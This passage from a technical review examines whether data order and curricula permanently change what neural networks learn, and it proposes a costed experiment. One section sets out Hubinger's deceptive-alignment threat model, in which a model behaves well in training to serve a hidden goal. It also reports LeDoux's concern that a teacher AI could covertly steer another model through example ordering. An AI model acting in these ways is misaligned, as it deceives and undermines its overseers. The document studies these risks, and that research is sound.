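The argument depends on most labels being right and the errors having no pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every label in a set of handwritten digits with a wrong one, and test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to rule out the correct digit for each image.

Real annotators' errors can also break the pattern. In *NoiseBench* (2024), models that find names in text memorized real errors immediately but simulated ones only after a delay. A model with random starting weights also overfitted the wrong labels in a check on one type of real noise, so pretraining can't be the whole cause. Annotators probably make similar mistakes on similar examples, which gives the network a pattern to learn.

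The training method also affects which labels a network learns first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, using the whole training set for every step. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. The same order appeared early in training on handwritten digits.

Memorizing wrong labels does not always reduce accuracy on new data. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learned addition from a training set with some wrong sums. By step 4,000, they gave the true answer to nearly all the mislabeled problems. They later memorized the wrong sums but still solved new problems almost perfectly, so test accuracy alone would not have revealed the memorization. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data* (2021), Xu, Qian and colleagues prove that training beyond the early phase can reduce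 test error when the noise rate is below a threshold and can increase it when the rate is above.

### Easy-first training with up to 80% noise

Wu and colleagues repeated their sweep of pacing functions on CIFAR-100 after randomly permuting 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels. They recalculated the difficulty scores for each noise level. A network rarely predicts the wrong label of a mislabelled image it has never trained on, so these images counted as hard and easy-first training was close to clean-first training.

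Clean-first training beat shuffled, random and hard-first training by a large margin at all four noise levels. But the best schedules at 20% and 60% noise were step and exponential functions, which Wu and colleagues describe as amounting to ignoring all the noisy data. A step function that starts with 80% of the images and never adds any would do this at 20% noise, and one that starts with 40% would do it at 60% noise. With a = 1.6, the exponential function adds only about 2% of the remaining images by the end of training. The best runs at these two noise levels therefore give no evidence that training on clean labels first protects a network from wrong labels later.

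At 40% noise, the same strategy would have needed a starting share of 60%, which the sweep didn't include. Easy-first training still won, so a gain doesn't require filtering out every wrong label, though the winning schedule may have kept most of them out for most of the run.

The random curriculum can't test for filtering, because its small starting set has the same share of wrong labels as the full set. Easy-first training also performed better on FOOD101N, a set of 310,000 food photographs with naturally noisy labels, although each schedule had only one seed.

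### Whether the baseline stopped early

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the network has memorized many wrong labels. If the shuffled runs had kept their last checkpoint and the curriculum runs had kept their best one, early stopping alone could have produced the gain.

That seems unlikely. In the main sweep, Wu and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose both the configuration and the stopping time, and they used the same set-up for the noisy runs. They don't describe the stopping rule for the shuffled baseline separately, but the shared set-up suggests it was the same. If so, the curriculum helped more than this form of early stopping.

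It is also unclear whether the 5,000 validation images had noisy labels. If they did, at 60% noise a one-point rise in true accuracy would raise accuracy on the noisy labels by only about 0.4 points. For a network with 50% true accuracy, the sampling error in estimating that accuracy would roughly double, from 0.7 points to 1.4. The chosen checkpoint could then be some way from the best one.

The learning rate may have weakened the baseline too. Under Wu and colleagues' decay schedule, the rate was still three-quarters of its starting value a third of the way through training. A curriculum run that never trained on wrong labels could safely finish its decay, but a shuffled run had to stop while its steps were still large. A shorter shuffled run that completed its own decay would be a stronger baseline.

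### Three explanations and four arms

A clean-first curriculum could help in three ways. It may filter out wrong labels, in which case the gain comes from the choice of data. It may end training before the network memorizes them, which would be a speed effect that longer training removes. Or the clean stage may make the network less likely to fit wrong labels later, which is a mechanism effect if it leads to a different final solution.

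An experiment with artificial label noise could separate these explanations by comparing four arms. A filter-only arm would train only on the correctly labelled examples. An early-stopped arm would train on all the examples in shuffled order, with its own learning-rate decay, and stop before memorizing the wrong labels. A clean-first arm would train on the correctly labelled examples and then on all the examples, while a shuffled arm would train on all the examples from the start. These last two arms would continue until they had fitted all the labels.

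| Comparison | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Filter-only and early-stopped | Filter-only is more accurate | Filtering |
| Filter-only and early-stopped | Equal accuracy | Stopping before memorization |
| Clean-first and shuffled, after both fit all labels | Clean-first is more accurate | A resistant state |
| Clean-first and shuffled, after both fit all labels | Equal accuracy | No lasting resistance |

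The filter-only arm should remove exactly the labels the researchers changed, because filtering by a difficulty score would also discard correctly labelled hard examples. The clean-first arm needs a normal learning rate when training on the wrong labels begins. If the rate has already fallen almost to zero, the network won't fit those labels, regardless of its earlier training.

The clean-first network could be resisting noisy labels only because it takes longer to memorize them. Plotting test accuracy against M would test this. If both arms follow the same curve, the clean stage has delayed the damage without reducing it. If the clean-first arm has higher accuracy at the same M, and keeps that lead after both arms have converged, the clean stage has changed the solution.

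### Evidence for filtering

In *Late Stopping*, the clearest case of filtering, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) trained a network on noisy labels, removed the examples it learned slowly, and repeated the process. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, they ranked 45,000 images by the epoch at which the network had first predicted the given label several times in a row. About 96% of the last 15,000 images were mislabelled, compared with 76% when they ranked by loss. The method restarted the network each round, so only the smaller training set carried over, and the gains can't come from a resistant state.

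*MentorNet* (2017) was an early attempt to learn a curriculum for noisy labels. It trained a second network to weight each example in the main network's loss, which improved accuracy on new data. Yuan and colleagues group it with methods that treat a low loss as a sign of a correct label. These weights can remove mislabeled examples from training as well as change when the network learns from them, so the improvement can't be attributed to order alone.

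*Beyond Random Sampling* includes a filter-only control, but its curricula sorted text by properties such as length, so the control can't show whether ordering the data would help beyond removing wrong labels.

### Evidence for early stopping

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that the usual kind of early stopping can be improved because no single stopping point suits every layer. They trained a ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 labels, froze its layers up to a chosen layer and retrained the rest on clean labels. When they froze more layers, performance peaked after less noisy training and fell further as noisy training continued.

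The progressive method trains the whole network for 25 epochs, keeps the early layers, then reinitializes the later layers and trains them for only a few epochs. Its average test accuracy was 1.8 to 5.1 points higher than that of ordinary early stopping in five noise settings. The smallest gain, from 60.6% to 62.4%, was well within the spread between runs.

This favours the early-stopping explanation and weakens an argument against it. Wu and colleagues' curricula probably beat shuffled runs stopped at their best checkpoint, but a progressive stopping rule might have narrowed that gap.

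Early stopping can also work without a validation set. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, track how much the network's predictions on its training set change between epochs. The changes are usually smallest just before the network starts to fit the wrong labels heavily, so that is a useful point to stop training.

### Evidence for a resistant state

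In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) compared two networks with the same architecture. One had trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels and had 95% test accuracy, while the other had trained with 50% label noise and had 58%. The researchers then trained each network on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network that had trained with noisy labels memorized the new label after 2 steps, and the other after 99.

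This is good evidence that training on clean labels can delay memorization, but the clean-trained network eventually memorized the label. The test also used one image at a time, without the correctly labelled images that would accompany it in a curriculum's last stage.

To track memorization more generally, Forouzesh and colleagues gave random labels to a batch of images, took one training step on it and recorded how much its loss fell. They undid the step before continuing and averaged these drops over training. Across networks of different designs trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, this average correlated at 0.88 with accuracy on the wrong training labels. Researchers could use it to see how long a clean-first network resists memorizing wrong labels once they are added to training.

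Early-learning regularization suggests that a network may need constant regularization to keep resisting wrong labels. Liu and colleagues added a loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones. Their ResNet-34 then avoided memorizing the wrong labels, even though those labels stayed in the training set. The same network trained without the term first learned many of the true labels and then memorized the wrong ones, so good early predictions alone did not prevent memorization.

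Pretraining studies give mixed support to the idea of a resistant state. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that pretraining on unlabelled images from the same domain, before introducing noisy labels, reduced later memorization and improved accuracy. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021), pretraining on ImageNet generally made networks more robust to wrong labels but did not improve accuracy on PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images. Pretraining adds data, so neither result isolates the effect of ordering a fixed set of examples.

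Networks trained on noisy data first can later forget the wrong labels. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) trained networks on one half of a data set and then on the other. The networks quickly forgot the mislabelled examples from the first half but retained simple examples they had learned early. A noisy-first arm might therefore recover during a long clean stage, and a comparison right after the last stage could mistake the effect of how recently each arm saw wrong labels for a difference in resistance to them.

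Order can matter even when nothing filters out the noisy data and no resistant state exists. *Learning from Data with Heterogeneous Noise using SGD* (2014) studies a problem with a single best solution, using one clean source of data and one noisy source. The learning rate at step t is c/t, and λ measures the curvature of the loss. After T steps, the effect that remains from noise at step t is roughly

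(c/t) × (t/T)^(cλ).

If c is below 1/λ, early noise does the most damage, so clean data should come first. Above 1/λ, late noise does the most damage and noisy data should come first. Both orders approach the same solution, so the better order's advantage is speed.

None of these experiments compares a clean-first network with a shuffled one after both have fitted every wrong label. They show that resistance can delay memorization, but not that a clean first stage changes the final solution.

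## Cases in which order changed the final solution

In the four-cluster task, order changed which solution small networks reached, and longer training did not undo the change. Lasting effects of order have also been reported in larger networks. None of those experiments sorts a fixed set of examples from easy to hard and then trains every arm for the same long period on shuffled examples, so each result needs to be checked for whether the effect persists, how much it varies between seeds, and whether something else could explain it.

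### Two steps in either order

Suppose a network takes one step on batch A and one on batch B, with learning rate ε. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two batches' losses at the starting weights θ. The step on A moves the weights to θ − εg_A, and this changes the gradient on B to about

g_B − εH_B g_A.

H_B is the Hessian of B's loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes as the weights move. The two orders therefore end at

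A then B: θ − εg_A − εg_B + ε²H_B g_A

B then A: θ − εg_A − εg_B + ε²H_A g_B

and the difference between them is ε²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B). Without curvature, order makes no difference. Halving the learning rate cuts the difference to a quarter.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, with a loss of ½w² on batch A and ½(w − 1)² on batch B. If w starts at 0.5 and the learning rate ε is 0.1, one gradient step on A and then one on B gives w = 0.505, while the reverse order gives 0.495, so the later batch has slightly more influence. If training continues on both batches together, every step multiplies the gap of 0.01 by 0.9, and after 100 steps the gap is less than one millionth. When the loss has only one minimum, continued training removes the effect of early order. But if the later loss had two valleys separated by a ridge at w = 0.5, the two runs would settle in different valleys.

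Training runs with different ordinary shuffles can also end in different valleys of the loss landscape. An order favours one valley only if it pushes the weights in a consistent direction. LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that repeating an order does this. Over 10,000 steps, equal pushes add up to 10,000 times a single push if they share a direction, but typically to only about 100 times if their directions are random.

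### Four orders of the same sums

LeDoux trained a small transformer to add modulo 9,973, using 300,000 pairs of numbers (a, b), or 0.3% of all possible pairs. Four runs started from the same weights and used every pair once per epoch, differing only in the order of the pairs.

| Order | Rule | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | Sort by the remainder of a after division by 99, then by a | 99.5% at epoch 487 |
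| Fixed random | Repeat one random order in every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 659 |
| Reshuffled | Draw a new random order for every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| By answer | Sort by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

Guessing would score 0.01%. The reshuffled run memorized its training pairs, but the run sorted by answer failed to. Each batch in the sorted run covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers, and the next batch covered different ones.

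Total exposure was the same in every epoch, so it can't explain the results. But none of the four orders runs from easy to hard, so the study is about order in general rather than curricula.

The networks that succeeded also differed in the frequencies they used to represent numbers. Like the Clock and Pizza networks, they used periodic patterns, and a pattern's frequency is the number of cycles it completes between 0 and 9,972. By epoch 3, the strongest frequency in the stride run was 101, or one cycle about every 99 numbers, the spacing used in the sort. In 50-epoch runs with spacings of 50 and 150, the strongest frequencies were 199 and 66, again close to 9,973 divided by the spacing. In the fixed random run, the strongest frequency was 2,205 early on and 3,234 at the end.

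All six seeds that LeDoux tried with the stride order settled on frequency 101, even though each used a different sample of pairs. With nearly 5,000 possible frequencies, that can't be a coincidence. This is the study's best evidence for a mechanism effect, because two networks with the same accuracy had different representations and the data order predicted one of them.

Whether networks with different frequencies compute differently depends on the level of description. According to McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, they can still follow the same algorithm. LeDoux also didn't test whether the differences persist with further training, because each run was stopped when it reached 99.5%. Continuing the stride run on reshuffled data would show whether frequency 101 remains.

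### Fixed batches and a baseline that may have been slow

The contrast between 99.5% and 0.30% is less well supported than the frequency result. The paper is a single-author preprint, and no independent replication appears to have been published. The reshuffled baseline was run with one seed. Within 700 epochs, the fixed random order succeeded with all six seeds and the stride order with five of six. The remaining stride run stalled at 20 to 25%.

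A fixed order repeats both the contents of each batch and the sequence of batches in every epoch. Reshuffling scatters the 256 pairs in a batch across different batches in the next epoch. LeDoux leaves separating the effects of batch contents and sequence to future work.

Each value of a occurs in about 30 training pairs, so a batch in the stride order contains eight or nine values spaced 99 apart, such as 5, 104 and 203. Frequency 101 may therefore reflect the spacing within each batch, rather than the relationships between consecutive batches that LeDoux claims it reflects. Shuffling the sequence of batches in every epoch while keeping each batch intact would show whether the sequence matters.

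LeDoux also reports that order accounts for about 85% of the gradient's size. This figure includes the random effects of whichever order a run uses, and it was slightly higher in the reshuffled run (87%) than in the two successful ones (83% and 84%), so it doesn't measure how much useful information the order supplied.

The baseline might also have succeeded with more training. Networks often learn modular arithmetic long after they have memorized their training examples, a delay known as grokking, and LeDoux saw possible signs late in the reshuffled run that grokking was approaching. Extending the run would require a new learning rate schedule, because the rate had fallen from 0.001 to 0.0000005. The successful runs finished before their rate had dropped by 5%. Weight decay had also shrunk the reshuffled run's input weights to less than a hundredth of their original size, so that run might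 have done better with other settings.

Reshuffled runs did succeed on an easier version of the task, which used a modulus of 97 and put about a quarter of all pairs in the training set. The table gives the average number of epochs over five seeds.

| Weight decay | Stride | Fixed random | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 230 | 253 |
| 0.05 | 390 | 381 | 437 |
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 1,206 | 1,776 |

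Here a fixed random order reduced the number of epochs by 9% to 32%, which looks like a speed effect. The failure at 9,973 is best treated as a lower bound on how long the reshuffled run would take to learn.

### Half the photographs first

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compares warm-started classifiers, which were trained to convergence on a random half of a data set and then on all of it, with classifiers trained on all the data from fresh random weights. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent for runs with Adam. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and logistic regression is a classifier without hidden layers.

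| Images | Model | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Three-layer network | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The reported spreads were at most 1.2 points, so the three large gaps are well outside ordinary variation. A speed effect can't explain them either. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the warm-started network trained for 700 epochs in total and the fresh one for 350. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on new images. Warm-starting barely lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, whose loss has no separate minima, as the two-step argument would predict.

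This experiment is a random curriculum with a single jump from half the data to all of it, so difficulty plays no part. Even a few epochs on the first half did damage, and the gap was larger when the first stage used a smaller share of the data. But the network trained on the first half of the images in both stages, so total exposure wasn't equal. A constant mixture with the same total exposure would show how much of the gap comes from timing.

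The result also depends on the learning rate. Most of the networks trained at a constant rate of 0.001 without data augmentation, and their accuracy was far below what a ResNet-18 can reach on CIFAR-10. When Ash and Adams varied the learning rate and batch size in both stages, some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones. Those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights from the first stage. These settings seem to have closed the gap by making the network forget what it learned in the first stage. This may be why Wu and colleagues' best random curricula, which started at a learning rate 100 times higher, did as well as shuffled training.

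Ash and Adams also found a way to keep some of the benefit of the first stage. Before the second stage, they multiplied every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and added a little random noise. In a simple network, shrinking the weights leaves the predicted labels unchanged but lowers the network's confidence. It also evens out the gradients, which are otherwise much larger for new images than for old ones. Networks treated this way generalized about as well as newly initialized ones and fitted the training data faster.

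Later studies reproduce the gap between warm-started and fresh networks but differ on how easily it can be closed. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that shrinking the weights or resetting the last layer worked well in a VGG-16 but helped only slightly in smaller networks. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained on 10% of the data for 1,000 epochs before training on all of it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved the warm-started network by 10.9 points and the fresh one by 10.1, so it barely narrowed the gap. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) found that resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the second stage began removed the gap.

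These results suggest that the first stage makes the network less able to adapt (loss of plasticity). *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) separates the ability to fit new data from the ability to generalize from it, and Ash and Adams's networks had lost only the ability to generalize. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links the loss partly to growing weights, because a step of a given size changes large weights proportionally less. It reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore much of the network's ability to learn new features.

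Warm-starting provides good evidence for a mechanism effect on a network's predictions, but only under some training settings. The early stage has a lasting influence when the learning rate is low and constant, but this influence can disappear at a higher rate.

### Blurred photographs first

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto trained image classifiers on blurred photographs and later switched to sharp ones. If the switch came too late, further training on sharp photographs did not restore normal accuracy. They compared this to critical periods in animals, when poor vision early in life can cause permanent damage.

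The experiment shows that early data can have a lasting effect, but it doesn't isolate order, because the baseline never trains on blurred images. An arm that trained on the same blurred and sharp images in the same amounts, but mixed together, would be a fairer comparison.

The learning-rate schedule adds another problem. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* examines a schedule in which the rate falls by 3% per epoch, leaving only 30% of it after 40 epochs. Under that schedule, a network that switches late spends longer on blurred images and then takes smaller steps on the sharp ones. In that study, restarting at a higher rate significantly reduced the damage, while restarting at a very low one made it worse. More severe corruption also left a larger gap. Unlike the warm-start gap, the damage did not disappear completely when the rate was reset, so the schedule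 may explain only part of it.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in networks without non-linear operations, so they don't require a complicated architecture. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) describes early epochs as decisive for regularization and for learning to combine several sources of information, and proposes a way to find the epoch at which a critical period emerges. This method would help researchers choose when to switch data in a curriculum experiment, but it wouldn't replace the mixed control.

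### Short sentences first in 96 artificial languages

*What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) comes closest to testing a conventional curriculum. It uses 96 artificial languages that differ in word order, such as whether the verb comes before or after its object. Some of these orders are common among human languages and others are rare. Earlier work had found that language models tend to learn the common ones more easily, which might help explain why they are common.

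For each language, the researchers trained three types of network on sentences of three to eight words, using three seeds for each type. The curriculum had six stages, one for each sentence length, and every stage after the first included a small sample of shorter sentences. The shuffled results came from an earlier study that used the same model settings.

The measure was each network type's ranking of the languages by perplexity. Results under the two regimens generally correlated less than results from two seeds under the same regimen. Three of the weakest correlations were 0.04 for LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) on sentences of three to eight words, 0.15 for simple recurrent networks on nine or ten words, and 0.28 for transformers on 11 to 20 words.

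The change didn't improve the match between the networks and human languages. On the shortest test sentences, the correlation between perplexity and how common a word order is went from −0.14 to 0.16 for LSTMs, where a negative value means common orders are easier. Neither value is statistically significant. On the longest sentences, common orders remained easier under both regimens. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that shuffled training may overstate the match, or that sentence length is too crude a proxy for what children hear.

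The comparison with the seed baseline makes this strong evidence that the regimen changed the trained networks, but it doesn't show that order permanently changed the solution. Training lasted only two epochs on each earlier stage, then continued on the last stage until perplexity stopped improving. About 75% of the sentences in that last stage had eight words. The curriculum networks therefore finished on a different mixture of sentences and trained more often on the longest ones.

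The networks trained with the curriculum were also worse on ordinary test sentences. Average perplexity for transformers on languages with the subject first and the verb last rose from 41.8 to 50.2. Accuracy at detecting the wrong type of verb fell for every type of network, from 77% to 63% for the simple recurrent ones. However, LSTMs did better on the longest sentences, so the curriculum didn't put them behind on everything. Training all the networks on shuffled sentences in a final stage, then comparing them at equal loss, would show how much of the change in ranking lasts.

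### High and low path dependence

A debate in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, depends on the same question. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger considers a model that behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. In training, it would look the same as a model with the intended goal, so the biases of the training process determine which of the two emerges.

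Hubinger finds the evidence on those biases too thin to choose one account, so he analyses two. If path dependence is high, the final model depends strongly on the course of training, for example on whether the model comes to understand its own training before or after its goals match the intended ones. If path dependence is low, training produces much the same model whatever its course, and what matters is which kind of model training favours overall, such as the simplest one that performs well.

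The follow-up post *path dependence in ml inductive biases* defines path dependence as how much the details of training affect a model's behaviour, including its behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. If path dependence is high, early interventions can have large effects, and predicting the final model requires knowing the order in which it learns features.

By this definition, the warm-starting results are direct evidence of path dependence, because networks that fit the same training data behaved differently on new images. The BERT clusters that Juneja and colleagues found also suggest path dependence, though they came from random seeds rather than a planned order. The 96-language study also measures behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but it can't separate path dependence from recency because its models had no common final stage. LeDoux's two successful networks are weaker evidence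 than their different frequencies suggest, because both answer almost every test pair correctly.

The learning-rate results suggest that path dependence varies with the training settings, so a single label for all neural networks would be misleading. None of these experiments involves a model that has goals or knows about its training, so they can't show which of Hubinger's accounts fits such a model. They also fix the data in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model's actions help determine what it trains on next, so a small early difference could reinforce itself, an effect these experiments don't measure.

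LeDoux raises a related concern that a teacher system choosing training data for another AI system might influence what it learns through the order of the examples, even if every example looked harmless. The evidence comes from one arithmetic task, where a stride chosen in advance determined the network's frequencies. LeDoux leaves open whether this works in large models that learn many features at once. As a safeguard, LeDoux proposes having a process outside the teacher's control shuffle the examples before training.

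## An experiment that separates speed from mechanism

The warm-starting, blurred-photograph and 96-language experiments did not rule out another explanation, because their arms differed in exposure or never shared a long final stage. An experiment on a small task with two known solutions could fix both problems for a few thousand dollars of computing time, but no published study appears to have run the full design.

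### A task with two known solutions

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to track the order of a few objects through a series of rearrangements. Three objects have six possible orders, and the network has to give the current order after each of up to 100 rearrangements.

The networks consistently learned one of two mechanisms. The associative mechanism combines each pair of neighbouring rearrangements into one, then combines neighbouring results in the same way, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements. The parity-first mechanism relies on every rearrangement being a series of swaps. In its early layers, the network works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even (the parity), which rules out three of the six orders. It then chooses among the other three by combining neighbours as before.

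Testing on sequences longer than those in training distinguishes parity-first networks from associative ones. Parity-first networks still get the parity right at lengths where they get the order wrong, while associative networks begin to get both wrong at the same length. Li and colleagues could classify networks this way after 10,000 steps. Probes and activation patching always gave consistent results, although the researchers caution that such signatures are necessary but not sufficient for a mechanism.

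GPT-2 networks split roughly evenly between the mechanisms, so a curriculum could shift the split in either direction. The outcome varied even between runs that differed only in data order. Networks first trained to predict parity alone consistently became parity-first, which gives the task a positive control. Training first on random targets made no difference.

Modular addition is a riskier choice. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reanalysed the original Clock and Pizza networks and found that, in both, two directions explained over 99% of the variation in a group of first-layer units, whose activations formed the same disc-like shape. Zhong and colleagues also saw networks switch between the two solutions as width and attention strength changed, so training order might have little effect on which solution a network learns once the architecture is fixed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context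 learning in transformers* (2026) offers an alternative task with four known solutions, which can be identified from either behaviour or attention patterns.

### Five arms from the same starting weights

The training set has 900,000 sequences, split equally among lengths of 10, 25, 50 and 100 rearrangements, and length is the difficulty score. The curriculum lasts 12,000 steps, which covers the period when networks usually settle on a mechanism. Each of its four stages lasts 3,000 steps and adds one length.

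| Arm | First 12,000 steps | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled (two runs) | All lengths equally | Baseline and its variation between shuffles |
| Easy-first | Length 10, then 10 and 25, and so on | Curriculum under test |
| Hard-first | Length 100, then 100 and 50, and so on | Direction |
| Random curriculum | A random quarter of the sequences, then half, and so on | Growing training set |
| Exposure-matched mixture | Constant shares of 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, shortest first | Total exposure |

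The shares in the last row come from the easy-first arm. Length-10 sequences fill the first stage, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, which adds up to 6,250 of the 12,000 steps, or 52%. Averaging the loss within each sequence before combining sequences gives short and long sequences equal weight in a mixed batch.

The hard-first arm is the weakest control. It reverses how often each level is used as well as the order, and every long sequence also contains shorter ones. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* avoided the first problem by making the starting and final mixtures mirror images, so both directions used every level equally often.

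A block consists of six runs that start from the same initial weights. LeDoux matched four orders by initial weights in this way, and *Voltic* (2026) used five matched pairs of runs for each of three tasks. One run in each pair trained on an easier task for 10,000 updates and then on the target task for 2,000, while the other trained on the target task for all 12,000. The run that started on the easier task reached higher accuracy in every pair, but both runs stopped at 12,000 updates, so faster learning could explain the result.

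Each arm gets its own learning rate for the first 12,000 steps, chosen from the same five candidates on three seeds that the main experiment doesn't use. The choice should depend only on test loss. If the easy-first and mixture arms end up with different rates, extra mixture runs at the easy-first rate would show whether the rate caused any difference between the arms.

### Seeds, runs and cost

The main comparison is between easy-first training and the exposure-matched mixture. Each run's outcome is a mechanism, so only blocks where the two arms differ affect the test. If 50% of mixture networks and 80% of easy-first networks became associative, the arms would differ in about 24 of 48 blocks, and a paired permutation test would have roughly an 80% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. Testing the random curriculum only if this comparison is significant avoids a correction for multiple tests.

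The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights. A run of 140,000 steps with batches of 128 sequences, close to the 20 epochs that Li and colleagues used, takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish it in 3.7 hours.

| Part | Runs | Steps each | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate tuning | 75 | 12,000 | 24 |
| Main experiment, 48 blocks of six | 288 | 140,000 | 1,067 |
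| Positive control | 12 | 140,000 | 44 |
| Continuations, two arms in 12 blocks | 24 | 128,000 | 81 |
| Optimizer-state swap, four copies in 12 blocks | 48 | 137,000 | 174 |

The total is about 1,390 processor-hours, which would cost about $2,800 at an assumed $2 per hour and take a little over a week on eight processors. A pilot should first confirm that shuffled training on mixed lengths still produces both mechanisms.

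### The common finishing phase

The curriculum ends at step 12,000, and all six runs in a block switch to the full training set. For the remaining 128,000 steps, they use the same batches in the same order at the same learning rate. This gives the slower arms time to catch up and lets the effects of the last curriculum stage fade. Any difference between arms that remains after this phase is a candidate mechanism effect, while differences that disappear were due to speed or route.

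As in the verb-agreement example, plotting parity accuracy against accuracy on the full order separates speed from route. Associative networks improve on both skills together, while parity-first networks master parity before they learn the order.

Achille and colleagues' experiments with blurred photographs show that a final phase of normal training can separate lasting effects from temporary ones. After an early deficit, every network trained on normal photographs for 160 epochs. Networks that had started with upside-down photographs or permuted labels recovered quickly, but blur that lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs did permanent damage, up to tripling the error.

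The phase has to outlast every process that carries traces of the curriculum forward. A gradient's weight in Adam's slower running average halves every 693 steps, and one pass through the data takes about 7,000 steps. Weight decay takes longer, with the 1/(ελ) estimate giving 200,000 steps for a decay strength of 0.1 and the learning rate of 0.00005 that Li and colleagues used. That is longer than the whole run. At a learning rate of 0.0005, which may suit networks trained from scratch, the estimate is 20,000 steps.

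Because a long phase doesn't guarantee convergence, the test loss should also be flat in every arm, and the differences between arms should not have changed over the second half of the phase. Some runs may not learn the task at all, and these count as unfinished. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), no run without a curriculum had begun to learn the largest problems after 500,000 steps, even though both arms also trained on the same distribution once the curriculum had ended.

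### Could a low learning rate freeze a temporary difference?

If the learning rate has already fallen when the finishing phase begins, the weights may move too little to erase a difference that would otherwise fade. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, the warm-start gap vanished after the learning rate was reset, which supports this objection.

A falling learning rate can't explain every lasting difference. Achille and colleagues also found permanent damage from blur at a constant learning rate, though the blur had to last longer. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* derives critical periods mathematically and links them to competition between sources of information during learning.

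In the proposed design, the finishing phase therefore starts at the full learning rate, holds it for 100,000 steps and lowers it only over the last 28,000. In 12 blocks, the easy-first and mixture runs then return to the full rate for another 128,000 steps. If the difference between them vanishes, the low rate had been preserving it. Restarting at a very high rate would be a poor test, because it could erase almost anything the network had learned.

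### Swapping the optimizer's state

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a review of how past training affects later updates, proposes swapping curricula while freezing the optimizer's state, or the reverse. The aim is to separate the effects of data order from those of the optimizer's running averages, which in Adam help set the size of each step.

Each test starts with two copies of a run's full saved state, including the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data. To test the effect of order, both copies keep the same averages and train on the same recorded batches in different orders. To test the effect of the optimizer, both copies train on the same batches in the same order, but one starts with its averages reset to zero. After these batches, both copies resume normal training.

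In the order test, the optimizer's averages match only at the start, because each copy updates them with its own gradients after that. A stricter version makes four copies of a shuffled run at step 3,000 and records the next 1,400 batches, about two half-lives of the slower average. Two copies train on these batches sorted by sequence length, and the other two train on them in shuffled order. All four run side by side so that one copy in each pair can use the step scaling from a copy training in the other order.

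| Batches | Scaling from the sorted run | Scaling from the shuffled run |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted | Ordinary sorted training | Sorted data, borrowed scaling |
| Shuffled | Shuffled data, borrowed scaling | Ordinary shuffled training |

If the final mechanism depends on the row, data order matters apart from its influence on Adam's scaling. If it depends on the column, the scaling is responsible. A 1,400-step window is a much weaker intervention than a 12,000-step curriculum, so finding no difference would not rule out Adam as a cause of the full effect.

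### From results to conclusions

The analysis needs a test for a difference and a criterion for "no difference". *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* recommends choosing a margin in advance and claiming equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval lies within it. With 48 blocks, the interval extends about 17 percentage points either way when the two arms have equal shares of associative networks, so 20 points is a realistic margin. A narrower margin would need more blocks.

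| Result after the finishing phase | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The positive control fails to shift the share | None, because the experiment can't detect a shift |
| Easy-first equals the mixture, and their skill curves coincided, but one was faster | Speed effect |
| Easy-first equals the mixture, but their skill curves separated earlier | Route effect |
| Easy-first differs from the mixture and the random curriculum, and the gap survives the continuations | Candidate mechanism effect of difficulty order |
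| Easy-first equals the mixture, and both differ from shuffled | Effect of exposure |
| Easy-first differs from the mixture but equals the random curriculum | Effect of the growing training set |
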